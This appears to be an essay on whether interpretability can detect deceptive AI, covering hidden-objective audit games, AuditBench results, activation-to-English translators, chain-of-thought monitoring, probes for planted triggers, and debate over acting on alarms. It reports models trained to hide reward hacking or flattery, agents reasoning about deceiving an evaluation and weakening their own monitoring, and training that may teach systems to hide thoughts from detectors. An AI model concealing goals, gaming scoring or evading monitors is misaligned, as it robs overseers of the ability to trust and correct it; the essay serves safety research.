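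People also behave better when they know someone is watching, yet we trust many of them. We can ask others who have known them for years, and most people have a lot to lose if they are caught. We also know roughly what a person can do and conceal. But testers can do things with an AI model that they can't do with a colleague. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggests, for example, questioning many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers and looking for inconsistencies.

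The argument from medicine therefore works well for faults that are common, visible and present whether or not the system is being tested. It is weakest for dangers that are rare, hidden or absent during tests. These are the dangers for which evidence from inside the model could be most valuable.

### A blind audit

Researchers can measure how much such evidence helps by hiding an objective in a model and seeing who finds it. They train the model to pursue the objective, then train it not to admit this. They give the model to teams that don't know the objective and score their answers against it.

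Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. The hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how answers are scored. This objective led the model to do dozens of odd things, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. A team that noticed the chocolate still had to find the objective behind it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

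Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways and taught models to hide it in two ways, producing 56 models. The auditor chatted with each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged one of the guesses correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

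| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many samples of the model continuing a piece of plain text | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many samples in which the auditor's side supplied the first words of the answer | 51.6% |
| Answers from the model after a change to its internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

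The three best tools used only the model's outputs. Tools that used its internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the auditor did 3 to 4 points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

A tool can distract the auditor. After a change meant to make them honest, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. An auditor can also have the right evidence and not see what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. A tool that names patterns in the model's internals pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

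The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of internals. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because narrow training changes only a small part of a model. The judge knew the right answer, but nobody would in a real audit, so someone would have to investigate all ten guesses.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. On the hardest group of models, the auditor succeeded 22.2% of the time on average across tools. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour of this kind, and audits of clean models never raise a false alarm. If an audit with the 22.2% success rate finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%. With the best tool's overall success rate of 58%, it would fall to about 4.5%.

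### Turning activations into English

A newer tool translates a model's internals into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from an activation *h*, the list of numbers that a layer produces at a given point in a text. One copy of the model turns *h* into a short English description *z*. Another copy gets only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training adjusts both copies to make the average error small:

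$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here *ĥ*(*z*) is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The translators scored 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score highly and still leave out what an observer needs to know. Suppose 99% of the variation in a model's activations comes from the topic of conversation and 1% from whether the model is about to deceive someone. A description that conveys the topic perfectly but omits the deception scores 0.99.

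The score doesn't guarantee that a description is true, either. The descriptions often invent details, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right. In one test, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit", but also mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. The researchers then edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into numbers, and added the difference to the activation. This worked about half the time, and the model then mostly ended its line with "mouse" or "house". So the part of the description about the planned rhyme had picked up something that affects what the model writes.

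Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a new round of the hidden-motive game, played on the model with the chocolate recipes. AI auditors with the translator found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without it, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The auditors had no access to the training data used to plant the motive, which earlier tools had relied on. The translator improved their results greatly, but they still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

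Companies already commonly use the method in audits before release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, it revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned, so someone who read only the outputs could not have seen this. This is a small part of the latent knowledge that the vault's owner wanted. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers translated the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. For most of their test models, this revealed a word that the model had learned to conceal, but the method detected emergent misalignment less well than the best alternatives.

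Descriptions of what a model believes are harder to check. Anthropic used this translator to estimate how often a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, and the estimates fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same change would appear if the internal pattern tracked only artificial-looking prompts or the usual format of a benchmark. The objection is right. It is the same problem as telling "diamond" from "diamond or convincing fake", and it matters in practice because a model that registers odd formatting doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it.

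*Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* argues that such tools are as opaque as the models they translate, and that people should trust them only as far as somebody has validated them. A commenter adds that simple tools can mislead too. He had read the parameters of a very small network and concluded that it had learned to match brackets. When he tried a few sentences, he found that it attended only to the latest bracket. He advises asking whether a particular claim makes a testable prediction, as the claim about the rabbit did.

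### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations because it is already in words. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* points out that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps, so its chain of thought may be informative on difficult tasks. It was informative about the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents reasoned openly about deceiving the evaluation.

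A model's chain of thought may not accurately show how it reached its answer, and it may become less informative from one model to the next, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. A company that relies on reading it therefore has to measure again, for every new model, how often this catches dangerous behaviour. It can do so without understanding the model's representations, but it needs cases in which it already knows what the model did.

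### People who see the concept but miss the fault

Even if interpretability works and an observer can see which concepts a system uses, she still has to notice when they are the wrong ones. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested this with 59 people and pictures of trespassers near railway tracks.

Participants saw a picture and an AI's verdict, "dangerous" or "not dangerous". They then saw five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. There was no real AI, and the researchers had chosen the pictures. The AI supposedly used any feature that all five pictures shared with the original and ignored any that varied. A system that judges danger should use the person's distance from the tracks and ignore the scenery.

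| Feature | Average rating when the AI used it | When the AI ignored it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background scenery | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants correctly preferred an AI that used the three relevant features. They should also have preferred one that ignored the scenery, because an AI that relies on it may fail in another place. Instead, they rated the AI that used the scenery slightly higher on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 rated the two kinds of AI almost equally, 14 preferred the one that used the scenery, and 5 preferred the one that ignored it. When the AI ignored distance, participants on average rated it higher if it used the scenery.

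An instruction video had warned participants that overly similar pictures could mean the AI wouldn't cope with new situations. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have asked which features matter for danger, an easier question than what the AI relied on, and so paid no attention to the scenery. In an earlier experiment with 33 participants, reported in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) found that people rated an AI that sensibly generalised across different actions no higher than one that consistently got the action wrong.

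The participants were novices, and someone who noticed the repeated scenery could still think that the AI had judged this picture well. Asking people whether the AI would work at another railway line would be a more direct test. Müller and Klausing also cite studies in which such pictures did help people find simple biases, such as a reliance on watermarks in medical images. But danger usually depends on how several things in a scene relate to one another, as in the trespasser example, rather than on a single feature such as a watermark.

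### Interpretability as one layer among several

Many people have hoped that interpretability would make AI safe to rely on. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that if people could look inside models, they might be able to systematically block every trick that gets a model to break its rules. A related argument is that a deceptive system can fake its outputs much more easily than its internal calculations.

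Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to find this argument convincing. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he objects that it holds tests of behaviour to a far stricter standard than interpretability. His doubts deserve extra weight because they count against his own field. The main difficulty he raises is proving that a model is not deceptive. Finding a pattern for deception is informative, but researchers who find none may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90% of a model, 99% or 99.99% to rule deception out.

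One reader replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. This would work in principle, but another reader estimated that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. A better reply is that companies heavily train a product's outputs to sound friendly, so its internals may be more reliable evidence than its words. If so, internals could be more useful for real products than for AuditBench's test models, which did not have this training.

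Nanda's conclusion is about systems far more capable than people, and by high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to methods it can test on specific safety tasks.

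An imperfect internal signal can help a lot if its errors differ from the reviewer's. The engineer in the earlier example catches 90% of dangerous runs and flags 5% of harmless ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 of her alarms are real. If an automatic check of the agent's activations first selects 90% of the 10 dangerous runs and 2% of the 9,990 harmless ones, she has about 209 runs to read instead of 10,000. If her errors are unrelated to those of the check, she flags about 8 dangerous runs and 10 harmless ones, so nearly half her alarms are real, though the overall hit rate falls from 90% to 81%. If she also flags all the harmless runs that the check wrongly selects, about 200 false alarms remain, and only about 4% of her alarms are real.

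### Whether anyone would act on it

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, doubts that internal evidence alone would persuade enough people to act. His 2025 Redwood Research essay, *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, describes a hypothetical case in which a well-tested tool reads a model's internals and reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, and that this is probably not an accident. People study the action and listen to the explanation, but still can't see what is wrong with the action. Greenblatt thinks they would not take a step as expensive as withdrawing the model.

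Internal signals sometimes persuade doctors. A recording of brain activity may lead them to treat a patient who has no outward symptoms, because earlier patients with similar recordings became ill. Greenblatt would largely agree, since he accepts internal evidence that has proved to predict behaviour. The example supports his main point, because doctors came to trust the recordings by comparing them with what happened to patients.

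He also thinks internal evidence can be useful even if it doesn't convince everyone. It can lead researchers to an input that makes the model do something plainly terrible, which everyone can understand. However, he warns that researchers who search hard enough may be able to make any model look bad. Staff who believe the evidence can take their own precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on a certain signal. OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let the cyberattack test continue shows that behavioural evidence isn't always persuasive either.

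### What to do after the alarm

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object that catching a dangerous thought doesn't show anyone how to fix the system that had it. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect developers to train the system until the detector stops flagging the thought, which may teach the system to hide the thought instead of giving it up. They think an advanced system's preferences will differ from those of its operators, so it would get more of what it wants by subverting its operators, and any system that is good at noticing opportunities would keep noticing this one.

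But a warning can be useful even to people who can't fix the problem. A smoke alarm helps people who can't put out a fire, because they can leave the building. Yudkowsky and Soares question whether everyone will just stop when the alarm goes off. OpenAI's decision to resume its tests two days after the July 5 alert supports their doubt.

Reading a model's internals has sometimes led to a repair. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Tracing an ordinary mistake with a single cause doesn't show that developers could trace and remove a general tendency to work against them, which is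 what worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

A company can reduce the risk of training a system to fool its alarms by keeping some of them out of training. If the alarms used in training stop going off but the others still do, the company has evidence that training has hidden the problem without solving it. This helps only as long as the company doesn't later train against the held-back alarms.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

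People can recognise some dangers without understanding the system. OpenAI recognised that its agents had weakened their own monitoring in October, though it couldn't explain why they had. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee that people will recognise the danger. Wiener's factory owner understood his bottle machine and still went bankrupt, and people who could see that the railway AI relied on scenery didn't mind.

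It may seem that understanding must be necessary when a danger leaves no trace outside the network, as in a model that behaves well until it meets a particular signal. But access to a model's internals is different from understanding them. Researchers can record many activations *h* from dangerous and harmless cases, and fit a simple formula, called a probe, that separates them:

$$\text{score}(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

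Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that dangerous cases get high scores, and nobody has to know what the weights mean. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such probes have detected when models with a planted trigger were about to misbehave. People can therefore trust a probe because of its record, much as they can trust aspirin.

A record requires examples, however, and the researchers had them because they had planted the trigger. Behavioural tests, probes and reviewers have no record on a kind of danger that has never occurred and that nobody has thought to stage. Understanding would help most here, because someone who knows how a system works can sometimes predict what it will do in a new situation. Nobody yet understands a large model well enough to do this reliably. Until somebody does, a company can't promise to recognise such a danger in time, but it can refuse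 to give the system enough access to do irreversible harm.
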